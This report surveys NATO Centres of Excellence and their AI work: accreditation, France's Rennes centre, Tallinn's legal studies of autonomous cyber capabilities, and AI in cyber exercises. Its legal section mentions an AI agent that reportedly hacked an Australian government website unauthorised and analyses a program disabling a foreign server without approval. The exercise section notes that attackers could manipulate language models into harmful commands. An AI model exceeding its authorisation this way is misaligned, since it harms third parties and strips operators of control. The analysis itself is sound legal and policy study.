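# NATO's Centres of Excellence and their work on artificial intelligence

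## How NATO accredits its Centres of Excellence, and the dispute over one for AI

A NATO Centre of Excellence (COE) is a group of military and civilian specialists who study and teach one subject for the alliance, such as cyber defence, military medicine or mountain warfare. One or more allied countries set up, fund and staff the centre. NATO then accredits it, formally recognising that it meets the alliance's criteria. Thirty centres were accredited in mid-2026. Several have worked on artificial intelligence (AI), but none has it as its main subject. During 2026, France and a group of Polish think tanks each proposed a centre that would focus on AI.

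### What a centre is

According to the alliance's reference page *Centres of Excellence*, NATO does not directly fund the centres, and they are outside the NATO Command Structure, the chain of headquarters that plans and runs the alliance's operations. A centre's study is therefore expert advice, and it becomes NATO policy or doctrine only if the allies adopt it. NATO deals with the centres through Allied Command Transformation (ACT), its strategic command in Norfolk, Virginia, which develops future capabilities. ACT runs the accreditation of new centres, coordinates the work of existing ones and periodically reassesses them.

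NATO created ACT when it reorganised its commands after the Prague summit of 2002, and the centres developed around it. An air power centre in Kalkar, Germany, was the first to be accredited, in 2005, and a counter-terrorism centre in Ankara followed in 2006. The newest on NATO's list, a centre for climate change and security in Montreal, dates from 2024.

Countries take part in one of three roles. The Framework Nation proposes the centre, develops its concept, provides the building and supplies much of the staff. A centre usually has one Framework Nation, though allies can share the role. Sponsoring Nations are other allies that contribute money and people. NATO uses "Contributing Partners" for countries outside the alliance that provide money or some other useful service. The terms are not quite settled, as Allied Command Transformation's *What Is a NATO Centre of Excellence?* (2025) also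 lists "Contributing Nations" as a role open to allies.

The centres work in four fields. They run courses and help with exercises, and they collect lessons from operations and training. They also maintain doctrine, the agreed guidance on how allied forces operate, along with the related technical standards, and they develop and test new concepts before NATO turns them into formal requirements. Allied Command Transformation's *NATO-accredited Centres of Excellence Bring Expertise to NATO Headquarters* (2026) reports that in 2025 the centres taught almost 20,000 people, ran over 150 courses that NATO had approved, looked after 42 doctrine publications and helped with more than 300 projects to develop or try out new concepts. These figures don't measure how often a commander or a ministry did something differently as a result, which is harder to find out for any expert body.

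Three centres account for most of the AI work examined in later sections. The Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn, hosted by Estonia and accredited by NATO in 2008, does research, training and exercises on cyber conflict and the law that applies to it. The Command and Control Centre of Excellence (C2COE) in Utrecht, hosted by the Netherlands and also accredited in 2008, works on command and control (C2), the process by which commanders understand a situation, decide, give orders and track how they are carried out. The Modelling and Simulation Centre of Excellence in Rome, hosted by Italy and accredited in 2012, works on the computer models that armed forces use to train and test ideas.

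### From offer to accreditation

NATO sets out a procedure with seven stages:

1. An ally offers to become the Framework Nation. The offer goes to the Chair of the Military Committee, the body in which the allies' chiefs of defence are represented. The ally may be answering a need that the committee has identified, or acting on its own initiative.
2. The head of ACT advises the committee, after coordinating with the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, who commands NATO's operations. The committee may then accept the offer and give ACT the task of developing the centre.
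3. The Framework Nation works out the concept and drafts an operational memorandum of understanding, the agreement among the participating countries. It presents the offer to other countries, and those that want to join negotiate the terms.
4. The Framework and Sponsoring Nations negotiate a second agreement with ACT, the functional memorandum of understanding.
5. ACT turns the Military Committee's general criteria into a list fitted to this particular centre. The Framework Nation requests accreditation, and a team from ACT visits and checks the centre against the list.
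6. The Military Committee and the North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest political body, approve the accreditation.
7. ACT reassesses the centre periodically, and the centre keeps its status only if it still meets the criteria.

Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Centres of Excellence* (2026) lists the general criteria: a genuine need for the centre, expertise useful to the alliance, no duplication of work by NATO or another centre, activities open to the allies, and a contribution to "transformation", NATO's word for modernising its forces and methods. An assessor can check openness by looking at who may enrol in a course. Need and duplication are matters of judgement, and assessors could decide either way on a technology as widely used as AI.

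Both the Military Committee and the Council decide by consensus, so a single ally can hold up a centre at the beginning or end of the procedure. In between, the Framework Nation does the expensive work of writing the concept, finding partners, fitting out a building and hiring staff. It can do much of this without knowing whether the Council will approve the centre, which is roughly what happened to France.

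### What NATO can ask of a centre

Each centre has a Programme of Work, its agreed list of tasks. A NATO command that wants help from a centre sends a request through Allied Command Transformation (ACT). According to ACT, such requests help shape the programme, alongside the priorities of the Sponsoring Nations and other interested parties. For example, if a NATO headquarters wanted to know whether its staff officers relied too heavily on AI-written summaries, it would send a request to ACT, which would pass it to a suitable centre, perhaps the one in Utrecht. The study would then compete for staff time with work the sponsors had requested.

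The sponsors have more influence in that competition. A steering committee with a representative from every Sponsoring Nation governs each centre, and the centres "maintain operational independence", as Allied Command Transformation (ACT) puts it. ACT can steer requests, point out overlaps and bring centres together, but it cannot give orders to a centre's staff or withhold funding, which comes from the nations. Its one real sanction is the periodic reassessment, which puts a centre's accreditation at stake and is too drastic for a disagreement over which topic a centre should study first.

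ACT presents this independence as a strength because it lets countries lead where they have particular expertise. It also means that the AI topics the centres study depend partly on what the sponsoring governments wanted and what the available staff could do, so the absence of a topic is weak evidence of how much NATO cares about it.

### The French plan for a centre in Rennes

NATO had a policy on AI well before hiring began in Rennes. Its first AI strategy, of October 2021, contained six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The revised strategy of July 2024 kept them. Governability includes people's ability to notice when a system behaves in unintended ways and to switch it off. The principles are brief, and someone still has to work out how an officer buying or using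 a particular system would test it against them.

France proposed a centre of excellence for AI in Rennes, the city in Brittany that already houses much of the country's military cyber work. The first public report came in May 2026 from La Lettre, a French political newsletter. According to Defence24's *NATO chooses France for AI*, which relayed the report, NATO had selected Rennes, its members would give formal approval in early June, and the centre would have around 50 staff. The headline was premature. Ministère des Armées' *Responsable juridique F/H*, an undated French defence ministry job notice for a legal officer to start in September, still referred to France's *candidature*, its bid to host the centre.

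The notice shows in unusual detail what a Framework Nation does before approval. The recruit was to take over drafting the memorandum of understanding, which colleagues had already begun, help hire the French staff, and equip the centre for full operational capability by summer 2027. The recruit also had to set up a postal address and a filing system, and secure the centre's legal status as an international organisation under the Paris Protocol, the 1952 treaty that governs NATO's military headquarters, and under the agreement on the status of allied forces stationed in one another's countries. The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, which builds and deploys AI for the French forces, was responsible for the work.

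The approval expected in June had not come by autumn. On 22 October, La Lettre's *Paris wins London and Berlin's backing for NATO AI centre in Brittany* (2026) reported that General Cyril Carcy, France's military representative to NATO, and Bertrand Rondepierre, the head of AMIAD, had persuaded London, Berlin and Rome to support the plan, "despite early US resistance". The centre was still due to open in 2027 if NATO approved it by Christmas. American firms have a commercial stake in this area. European forces rely on US companies such as Palantir for much of their AI-enabled military software, according to a Reuters report relayed by EconoTimes' *France Seeks NATO Recognition for Planned Rennes Defense AI Center* (2026). Any link between this reliance and Washington's position is speculation.

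Three weeks later, on 12 November, the French defence ministry instead announced an International Center for Artificial Intelligence in Defence (ICAID), in the same city but outside the NATO framework. It did so because NATO had paused the creation of new centres while it reviewed its policy on them, according to Euronews reporting that EconoTimes summarised. Le Monde Informatique's *Rennes va accueillir un centre international dédié à l’IA de défense* (2026) likewise described a freeze by the alliance that France was unwilling to wait out. It is unclear when the pause began. On 22 October La Lettre still expected a decision by Christmas, so either the pause came later or French officials had hoped for an exception. The ministry's stated aim is still for the centre to gain NATO recognition, according to Euronews' *France to spearhead new AI defence resilience centre with partner nations*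 (2026).

The plan had also become smaller, or at least more cautious. Le Monde Informatique reported a minimum of 34 civilian and military staff, 17 of them French, compared with about 50 in the May report. Six allies had shown interest, but none had committed. Reuters, again through EconoTimes, reported that neither the funding nor the membership was final.

The founding conference took place in Rennes on 19 and 20 November, with representatives of 22 nations expected. *La France lance un centre international de l’IA de défense à Rennes* (Boero, 2026) had given the second day as the date of the official launch. By that evening, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden had officially stated their intention to join, according to the ministry's announcement as carried in onvista's *Fünf EU-Länder planen Zentrum für KI in der Verteidigung* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden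 join France to set up international AI defense* (2026) adds that the participating nations have yet to draft the centre's founding texts, and that the ministry now aims for full operational capability "in the course of 2027". A further meeting in March 2027 is to make the commitments formal. Britain, whose support La Lettre had reported in October, was not among the four. Joining a centre means sending money and people, a much larger commitment than backing another country's bid within NATO.

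ICAID is, for now, a French project with four declared partners. France is finding partners and negotiating texts, as a Framework Nation does midway through NATO's procedure, but without the Council's approval at the end. France loses no funding, because NATO would not have paid for the centre anyway. Legal status is more difficult. The Council can extend the Paris Protocol to bodies established under the North Atlantic Treaty, but a centre outside the alliance needs another legal basis for its foreign staff. ICAID also has no place in the system through which ACT passes NATO's requests to accredited centres. France does gain some freedom over membership. An accredited centre must open its activities to every ally, whereas ICAID is open to "like-minded nations", so its founders can decide who qualifies.

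### One centre for AI, or AI in every centre

On 29 June 2026, a little over a week before NATO's summit in Ankara, the Polish foundation SET and 15 other organisations took a rival to France's proposal to the head of Poland's National Security Bureau, which advises the president. Fundacja SET's *Centrum Doskonałości NATO ds. AI* (2026), published the next day, bases its argument on the claim that none of NATO's 30 centres has AI as its core field. Karolina Grenda, a reserve colonel who initiated the plan, called this a "structural gap", given that NATO places AI first among disruptive technologies and has a strategy calling for its faster adoption.

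The case for Poland rested on its computer scientists and cyber specialists, its high defence spending as a share of national income, and its officers' experience defending the alliance's eastern flank. The foundation pointed to Estonia, which built an internationally respected centre in Tallinn after the cyberattacks of 2007. The comparison is slightly simplified, since Estonia had already proposed its centre in 2004, but it shows how a small host can come to lead a field. The proposal's backers knew about the French bid and wanted Warsaw to compete with it, but as civil-society groups they had no power to make an offer to the Military Committee. In November the Polish government declared that it intended to join the French centre.

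The count is right, but it does not settle whether NATO needs an AI centre. AI is a technique used within other fields, and the existing centres are already applying it or doing closely related work. The air operations centre in Lyon has built ALEXO, a planning tool for air-to-air refuelling that, according to Allied Command Transformation, replaces manual work with automated decision support. The cold weather centre in Norway has opened an Arctic test site for uncrewed systems and autonomous sensors, and the naval mine warfare centre in Belgium supports experiments with uncrewed systems at sea. The centre in Tallinn has lawyers, the one in Rome works on simulation, and the one in Utrecht has specialists in command. Someone who knows how to clear a minefield is better placed to judge an AI tool for that task than a generalist in Rennes or Warsaw. A central body might draw scarce AI specialists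 away from the centres that have the military knowledge.

The rule against duplication also counts against a centre covering AI in cyber defence, simulation and command, because it would overlap with three accredited centres. Such a centre could also duplicate the work of NATO's own bodies. In 2022 the allies' defence ministers set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to help put the principles of responsible use into practice, and its first task was to develop a certification standard for AI systems.

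If taken strictly, this objection would also count against centres that NATO has already accredited. Modelling and simulation is also a technique used in every military field, and NATO accredited a centre for it in 2012. Cyber defence matters to every headquarters and has had a centre since 2008. Both centres have methods that others can borrow, and the better argument for an AI centre is that testing AI systems calls for shared methods too. A test has to establish how often a system fails, on what kind of data, and how its operator would know. Much of the method is the same whether the system plans refuelling or analyses satellite images. If each centre develops its own method, the alliance may end up with several standards of proof, and an ally may have no good reason to trust a system that another ally has passed.

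ICAID's announced remit is fairly close to that narrower job. According to Le Monde Informatique, the centre will work on shared methods and reference standards for evaluating AI, on the conditions for deploying it, and on making allies' tools work together. It will not build AI services for the armed forces, and AMIAD will continue to develop systems for France. The first example of the centre's approach was a contest in Rennes from 12 to 14 November, in which eight teams, three of them foreign, worked on using military staff maps to improve logistics. A remit limited to evaluation would have a reasonable chance of passing the duplication test, and a better chance than the broader mission in the Ministère des Armées notice, which is to support the development and deployment of AI across allied forces.

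### The reported closure at Utrecht

La Lettre also reported in October that NATO was "pruning its centres" and that the command and control centre in Utrecht was set to close. If the report is correct, the policy review is much more serious than a delay for new centres. However, this is La Lettre's account, not a decision announced by NATO or the Dutch government. NATO still listed Utrecht among the accredited centres in May 2026, and Allied Command Transformation still gave the total as 30 in July, but both predate the October report and so do not contradict it.

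NATO does not own the centre in Utrecht, so the wording also needs care. The alliance can end the centre's accreditation, while the Netherlands and the sponsors can withdraw their money and staff, with or without NATO's encouragement. If they do, the centre's published studies on AI in command will remain available, but its staff will no longer revise them as the technology changes.

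## Legal analysis of AI at the Tallinn centre

In 2019, two years before NATO adopted its first AI strategy, lawyers working with the Tallinn centre began writing about autonomous cyber capabilities, meaning software that can carry out defensive or offensive cyber actions without real-time human intervention. They have mostly asked whether a state that uses such software can still comply with international law, and who is responsible for the damage when something goes wrong.

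### Who writes the studies, and whom they bind

The centre's Law Branch writes some studies itself and relies on outside academics for many others. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (Liivoja and Väljataga, 2021) expanded a 2019 working paper into a book of thirteen chapters, most of them by university lawyers. The centre also holds CyCon, an annual conference on cyber conflict with peer-reviewed proceedings. The centre and several partners maintain the Cyber Law Toolkit, an online collection of more than 30 cyber incident scenarios, each with a legal analysis.

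The centre's legal studies do not bind states. The 2021 book carries a notice that it contains only its authors' opinions, and because the centre is outside NATO's command structure, its studies are not alliance policy either. States make international law through treaties and through practice that they accept as law. *Noteworthy Releases of International Cyber Law Positions* (2020), from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, argues that only states can settle the unclear areas of cyber law with authority.

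Expert work can still influence governments, because a legal adviser with a few hours to answer a question will look for a reference book. Allied Command Transformation's *How NATO-accredited Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence Advances Legal Interoperability* (2025) reports that member states routinely refer to the centre's legal resources. The command has some interest in presenting the centres as useful, but the claim is plausible, especially for the Tallinn Manual.

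### The Tallinn Manual and its unfinished revision

The Tallinn Manual is a set of numbered rules on how existing international law applies to cyber operations, with a commentary on each rule. The first edition (2013) covered the most serious operations, which amount to a use of force or take place in war. Nineteen experts wrote the second, *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which added everyday incidents below that level. According to CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual*, the manual represents only its authors' views, not those of NATO, the centre or the centre's sponsoring countries.

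A third edition of the Tallinn Manual has been in preparation since 2021. Michael Schmitt, the American law professor who directed the second edition, is also directing this one, and CCDCOE opened an online tool for experts to suggest changes that reflect new state practice. Work was apparently still under way in 2025. *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual* (2025), from the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, announced a contribution on the peaceful settlement of disputes but did not name the edition. The centre still presents the 2017 edition as the latest and gives no date for the next.

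The 2017 edition barely touches on AI. In defining "software agents" and "worms", the experts acknowledged that such programs can operate autonomously, but they did not examine the legal consequences. The third edition may go further, but its stated purpose is to take account of what states do and say, so AI may get little space if governments have said little about it.

Another group is writing a manual on AI, the *West Point Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*. The Centre for International Law's *AI Manual Workshop Event Report* (2026) describes a meeting in Singapore in April 2026 that contributed to it. The standard work on military AI may well come from somewhere other than Tallinn, which produced the standard work on cyber operations.

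### Control in advance

The 2021 book begins with the meaning of autonomy. Tim McFarland, a researcher at the University of Queensland, argues that a system is autonomous to the extent that it can pursue a goal, sense its surroundings and select a response without consulting its operator. Because this is a matter of degree, he sees little use in the common division of machines into automatic, automated and autonomous ones. He also rejects the idea that autonomous software is software that nobody controls.

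A basic firewall, which checks traffic against fixed requirements, has very little autonomy. An intrusion prevention system has more if it can assess whether activity is malicious, reconfigure the firewall and remove infected email attachments. McFarland's most advanced examples are the programs that competed in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. They searched for flaws in their rivals' software, wrote attacks to exploit them and repaired their own flaws without human help. In McFarland's view, people still exercised control over these programs, but did so before the programs started, by setting the goal and writing the code.

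This works best for software that follows written rules. Much modern AI instead learns its behaviour from data, and McFarland answers that the learning process must count as the operator's intent. That is a sensible way for lawyers to assign responsibility, but it describes some recent events poorly. *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, lists several 2026 cases in which AI agents (systems that plan and take a series of actions with software tools) broke into outside computers. In one, an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website without instructions or authorisation. Someone had chosen to run the agent, but it would be odd to say that the break-in expressed that person's intent. How well an operator can control software in advance depends on how well they can predict what it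 will do.

Dustin Lewis of Harvard Law School makes that ability a condition for applying the law. In his view, people acting for the state must sufficiently understand how the software performs and its effects in the particular circumstances. They must work out which law applies, check the planned use against it, set limits, and adjust those limits if circumstances change. Afterwards they must establish whether the use was lawful and, if not, ensure that the state takes responsibility. Lewis hedges nearly every step with "arguably". If he is right, a ministry that runs a program nobody there understands has failed to apply the law properly, even if the program never does any harm.

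A foreign government or an international judge cannot assess an operation without knowing that it took place and who was behind it. A chapter by Ashley Deeks of the University of Virginia examines a similar problem within the state, asking whether cyber autonomy undercuts democratic accountability. Cyber operations are covert by nature, and Liivoja and Väljataga cite her chapter for the point that autonomous ones are particularly likely to escape oversight by parliaments, governments and courts. If the software acts in seconds and its operators learn of it later, a minister may have nothing to report to parliament until the harm is done.

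### A program disables a server abroad

Liivoja and Väljataga think defensive software is a harder case for lawyers than offensive software. A state usually builds an offensive tool for a single operation, so its lawyers can study the target beforehand. A defensive program that acts inside other people's networks must, on its own, identify the threat, trace its source, and decide how and when to respond.

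Suppose an ally's defence ministry uses such a program to guard its network. The program detects an intruder copying files and traces the traffic to a server in a third country. It attributes the intrusion to that country's government and disables the server within seconds, without human approval. But the server belongs to a small hosting company, and another state's intelligence service had hijacked it.

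The act is almost certainly attributable to the ally. Under the law of state responsibility, a state answers for what its organs do, even when an official exceeds his or her authority. The ministry is an organ, the program is its tool, and a person decided to switch the program on. The ally would still be responsible if a contractor ran the program on the ministry's instructions. The third country's main difficulty is proving who disabled the server. The editors cite the book's chapter on attribution, by Samuli Haataja of Griffith Law School, for the point that this difficulty affects all cyber operations, however autonomous they are.

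The book's editors cite Schmitt's chapter for the view that an inadvertent breach of sovereignty is still a breach. On this view, the rule does not require knowledge or intent, so the ally cannot excuse itself by saying that nobody meant to touch the server. EJIL: Talk! treats the matter as less settled and leaves open whether the obligation includes some element of intent.

Whether an operation counts as a breach also depends on the amount of damage. In 2026 Agnes Kasper, the head of the centre's Law Branch, and Karine Veersalu, a former researcher there, compared allies' published legal positions. According to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, a trade-press account of their paper, most allies would probably see a breach where an operation causes physical damage or injury, and none where the effects are negligible. Cases in between depend on scope,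 scale, impact and severity. A disabled server at a small company is one such case. If the same server ran a government service, the third country could also argue that the ally had interfered with its governmental functions, which the Tallinn Manual treats as a separate ground.

Britain, with some support from the United States, regards sovereignty as a guiding principle, not a rule that a state can break. On that view, the third country would have to rely on another rule, such as the ban on intervention. A state violates that ban when it coerces another state in matters that state is entitled to decide, such as its elections. Disabling a server by mistake would hardly count as coercion. Britain could therefore consider the accident lawful even if most allies considered it unlawful.

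The ally might reply that it was taking a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act by which a wronged state tries to make the wrongdoer stop. This defence fails because a countermeasure is lawful only against the state that committed the original wrong, and the third country's government had done nothing. The International Law Commission, the UN body that codified the rules on state responsibility in 2001, commented that a state which takes countermeasures on its own assessment does so at its own risk. The original intrusion may not even have been unlawful, because international law does not prohibit espionage as such, and the intruder was only copying files.

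An ally whose program blames the wrong country could still plead an honest mistake of fact. Liivoja and Väljataga question how far this defence could apply, especially if people regard autonomous technology as inherently unpredictable. A ministry that knows its program sometimes makes this error will find it hard to argue that the next one was reasonable. Liivoja and Väljataga add that a state arguably has a duty to take precautions before using countermeasures, a point they draw from Peter Margulies's chapter.

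One could also argue that the third country failed in due diligence, the duty not to knowingly let others use one's territory for wrongful cyber acts. ComplexDiscovery reports that most allies consider this duty binding, while Britain and the United States do not think it is binding yet. Because the duty covers only what a state knowingly allows, the argument would fail here unless someone had warned the third country about the server and it had done nothing.

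In peacetime, a commander is probably not criminally liable under the international law of war crimes, because a war crime requires an armed conflict. National law may still provide for punishment or dismissal.

In wartime, the result depends partly on whether disabling the server was an "attack", since the main rules protecting civilians apply to attacks. Rain Liivoja sets out the competing definitions in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026). The narrowest with public support covers operations that can reasonably be expected to injure people or damage physical objects. A wider one also covers a loss of function that can only be repaired by replacing components. A third covers any operation that disables a system, and the widest covers the destruction of data alone. If the hosting company can restart the server the next morning, only the last two definitions could apply,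 and the widest only if data were lost or corrupted.

A prosecutor would also have to prove the commander's state of mind. A commander who deliberately uses a program to commit a war crime is guilty in the ordinary way. But a commander whose program errs will more often have been careless or accepted a risk. Liivoja and Väljataga find that international criminal law does not adequately address those states of mind.

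The doctrine of command responsibility does not clearly fill the gap. It makes commanders liable when they fail to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates they control, but a program is not obviously a subordinate and cannot form a guilty intent or serve a sentence. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias address the question in their chapter, which the editors cite for the view that extending the doctrine to autonomous software is controversial but might work with adjustments. Until a court or a treaty makes those adjustments, the most likely outcome is that the state is responsible and no individual is imprisoned.

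### Whether autonomy changes the law

The editors, Liivoja and Väljataga, draw on Haataja's chapter to argue that, apart from the old problem of proof, the law of state responsibility seems "quite capable of addressing increases in autonomy". Many of its rules do not depend on anyone's state of mind, so they apply to damage by a program much as they apply to damage by a soldier. The editors doubt that the law needs a complete overhaul.

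Many specialists still think that AI changes cyber operations in degree and not in kind, because the range of possible effects stays the same. Some participants took this view at a workshop on AI, cyber operations and international law that the US Army Cyber Institute and the Netherlands Defence Academy held in November 2025. Others replied that the technology is developing too quickly for anyone to be sure, and that the number of operations could exceed what states can defend against. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026), which reports the discussion, supports the first view.

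Sceptics accept that the rules apply but doubt that anyone can use such software lawfully except in simple settings. In war, a commander has to distinguish military from civilian targets and weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Both judgements depend on context that software handles badly, and much of the internet serves soldiers and civilians alike. An attacker can also disguise the origin of an operation, causing the program to retaliate against an innocent country and start a second dispute. Maria Tolppa of the centre's Law Branch shares part of this concern, writing in the Lieber Institute's *New Technologies, Armed Conflict, and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that a system cannot always determine on its own whether a civilian object has become a military target.

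Stuxnet, the worm discovered in 2010 that sabotaged an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, shows that autonomous software can be selective, because it found and manipulated a specific type of industrial controller without further instructions from its makers. But McFarland quotes an estimate by researchers at the security company Symantec that the work may have taken five to ten core developers six months, with a replica of the plant's equipment for testing. Developers of a program that guards a ministry against unknown intruders cannot test it in advance on a replica of the particular server it will disable.

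The two sides mostly answer different questions, and the sceptics' question matters more to someone deciding whether to switch a program on. Liivoja and Väljataga connect the two questions by asking whether people can comply with the law while using the system. If the software cannot make a judgement that the law requires, someone must make it beforehand, intervene in real time, or restrict the program to places where the judgement is easy.

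The legal remedy for unreliable software is therefore to limit its use, but this makes the software less useful. The editors also observe that states want autonomy mainly for its speed, precision and capacity to process data, and that having a human check every step would remove most of the benefit. The defence ministry could let its program block traffic on its own network at machine speed and require a person's approval for anything abroad. This would avoid most of the legal trouble in the example, but the ministry would lose the fast counterstrike that may have been its reason for buying the program.

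### CyCon since 2025, and the baseline for allies

AI has taken up a growing part of the centre's legal programme. Speakers at CyCon 2025 discussed legal reviews of military AI and the use of AI in military decisions. *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (Pouw and Pijpers, 2025) discusses the use of AI in cyberattacks. Pouw and Pijpers, both Dutch officers, also helped to organise the workshop in November 2025. AI featured in both the legal and technical tracks of CyCon 2026, held in Tallinn in May, according to the Belfer Center's *Securing Tomorrow* (2026), which reviewed the 21 papers in the proceedings.

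By then some of the discussion had turned to how a ministry should buy software that it can use lawfully, rather than whether the law applies. Anke Allenhöfer argued at CyCon 2026 that a state should write its legal obligations into procurement. According to the Lieber Institute's summary of the argument, contracts can require tests, audits and continued access to information about the system. This is probably more useful than asking whether a program can be a subordinate. A ministry has most influence over a supplier before it signs the contract, and it cannot carry out the checks Lewis describes if the supplier withholds the test results.

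*International Legal Perspectives on Cyber Operations: A Common Baseline for NATO Allies* (2026), by Kasper and Veersalu, deals with cyber operations in general. Seventeen allies have published national positions, and a 2024 European Union declaration covers ten more. Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Turkey have no published position. Kasper and Veersalu suggest that the 27 positions could become the basis for a formal NATO position, and that the alliance should take them into account as it reviews its 2020 doctrine for cyberspace operations.

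ComplexDiscovery's trade-press summary of the paper covers topics from sovereignty and countermeasures to human rights and the law of armed conflict. It does not mention AI, though the paper itself may do so in passing. The baseline is still relevant to AI because the allies judge a use of force by its effects, not its means. If a cyber operation brings down an aircraft, the same test applies whether a person or a program chose the target. But agreement on effects does not settle how much testing a state owes others before it lets a program act alone, or whether it may plead the program's mistake.

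New treaty rules on these points are unlikely soon. Liivoja reports that several panels at CyCon 2026 considered broad treaty reform unrealistic for now, which leaves national positions, legislation and operational guidance as the alternatives. The next useful step may be for a few allies to add a paragraph on autonomous software to their published positions.

### What lawyers need from engineers

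Legal analysis can show which facts matter and, once they are known, who bears responsibility. In the example, the ally cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the program, and the legal outcome depends on how much damage the program did and which country it identified as the attacker. Legal analysis cannot show how often the program identifies the wrong country. Measuring that requires running the program against realistic intrusions, including some in which the attacker has planted false clues, and counting the errors.

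According to the Lieber Institute's report on the November workshop, techniques for testing AI are limited, and a commander acting in good faith may struggle to assess whether relying on a system is reasonable. Reasonableness is a legal standard, and a lawyer needs test results to apply it to a program.

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to review new weapons before using them. Tolppa argues that a review should examine a system as its users will actually employ it, including its data, its likely failures and its vulnerability to deception. She also wants clear triggers for a fresh review, since updates, retraining and new settings can change how a system performs after lawyers have approved it.

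## AI in cyber exercises and military simulations

The Tallinn centre holds two large exercises a year. In Locked Shields, national teams defend computer networks against attackers in real time. Crossed Swords trains cyber headquarters and technical specialists to plan and carry out offensive and defensive operations. Both now involve AI, and engineers could use either to collect the test results that lawyers need. The centre in Rome works with simulated forces and terrain, where AI can play the enemy or write the scenario.

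### Locked Shields

The centre has organised Locked Shields every year since 2010. The defenders, called blue teams, play a rapid reaction force sent to help Berylia, a fictional ally, while a red team attacks on behalf of the hostile state of Crimsonia. *Next Steps in Cyber Blue Team Automation* (Dijk, Melella and colleagues, 2025) explains that each blue team looks after more than 140 physical and virtual machines. Teams earn points for stopping attacks and reporting incidents, and also for keeping services available, which discourages them from protecting servers by simply switching them off.

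Locked Shields 2026, held in April, brought together more than 4,000 people from 41 nations, according to NATO CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026). Over two days, 16 teams faced about 8,000 attacks on systems that included power grids, 5G networks and, for the first time, an election system. More than 100 companies contributed. The centre credits its academic and industry partners with bringing AI into "key components of the exercise", but does not name those components or explain who supervised the AI.

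A representative of the centre told the defence publisher Janes on 30 April that the most novel lesson was that large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now operate with few restrictions on what they can do for attackers or defenders. The representative called them "a massive force multiplier" for both sides that had not existed in that form a year earlier (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise*).

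That is an informed impression, but the public results are not detailed enough to check it. *Locked Shields 2026* (Kovacs, 2026) lists the three highest-scoring teams in no particular order: France with Sweden, Latvia with Singapore, and Germany with Austria, Luxembourg and Switzerland. The list does not show which teams relied on AI or what they used it for. If AI helped attackers and defenders equally, it might not have changed the scores.

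Companies have been less cautious. Alias Robotics took its own language models to the exercise, and its post *Military-Grade Sovereign AI* (2026) describes the event as "an irreversible turning point". This claim deserves little weight, because the company is describing its own product and there are no published team scores.

### A defending team made of software

The most detailed public work on AI at Locked Shields is a 2021 design for automating a whole blue team, by Roland Meier of the Swiss defence procurement agency armasuisse and several colleagues. Sensors collect network traffic, event logs and users' requests for help, and a database combines them into a picture of the network. AI models add to this picture, for example by marking an event as suspicious. Separate control logic determines when to act, and "actuators" then change a firewall rule or restart a machine.

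Dijk and colleagues, who include Meier and a researcher at the Tallinn centre, examined what language models add to this design. If a user in Berylia writes that a payments page will not load, a language model could pick out the address and error code, find the matching log entries, draft a command to restart the service and write a reply. Older software handled free text badly, so a person had to read every such message. Dijk and colleagues would start by using language models to handle these requests, written reports and faulty settings, and to combine data from several sources.

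Dijk and colleagues see the shortage of high-quality data for training and testing the models as a key obstacle. Another problem is hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce false statements that look right. A fully automatic team has no human analyst who may catch an invented log entry. An attacker might also manipulate the model into issuing harmful commands. Dijk and colleagues offer a research plan but report no score for a working automated team.

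A joint AI research team from armasuisse, the Tallinn centre and the Netherlands Defence Academy has continued testing since then. In March 2026 it took part in the Partners' Run, the final rehearsal for Locked Shields, in which 16 blue teams faced about 6,000 attacks. Mauno Pihelgas, a team member who co-wrote the 2025 paper, described the work on the website of Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software. The team has explored using AI agents to sort large numbers of alerts, add context to them, and rank incidents by the threat to services.

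In one experiment, several machines had the same vulnerability, and each machine's agent found it separately, at a slightly different stage. Pihelgas concludes that sharing information could have sped up detection considerably. Exercises are good at producing this kind of finding, because the duplicated work is visible without a control group and the remedy is fairly clear.

Pihelgas does not report the team's score or how often a person had to correct an agent. The programme of Swiss Cyber Storm, a security conference, describes Meier's talk as presenting "early-stage prototypes" of a blue team that could support human defenders or operate independently; fully autonomous defence is still the goal.

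### Crossed Swords

Crossed Swords is much smaller, with about 240 people from 40 nations taking part in 2025, according to *Exercise Crossed Swords*, a set of slides by the exercise's director and deputy director, Dall and Hladky. Two cyber headquarters each represented a fictional nation. The Estonian Cyber Command led one and NATO's own cyber centres led the other, Estonian World's *Cyber exercise Crossed Swords starts in Tallinn* (2025) reports. Their staffs planned operations with legal advisers, special forces and information operations specialists.

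The organisers deliberately kept the AI experiment modest. They put freely available language models on their own server, which had limited computing power, and loaded it with unclassified documents: the scenario, descriptions of the fictional countries, NATO's planning directive and its doctrine for cyberspace operations. They used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the documents for relevant passages and passes them to the model with the question. For instance, a planner could ask which of the enemy's ports depended on a single power station and get an answer drawn from the country descriptions.

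People made the decisions, using the model for advice. Dall and Hladky write that the model produced in seconds what would have taken several hours to compile, but that an expert still had to check the output for errors and gaps. They do not report how long the checking took or how many errors it found, so the overall time saved could be anywhere from very little to several hours.

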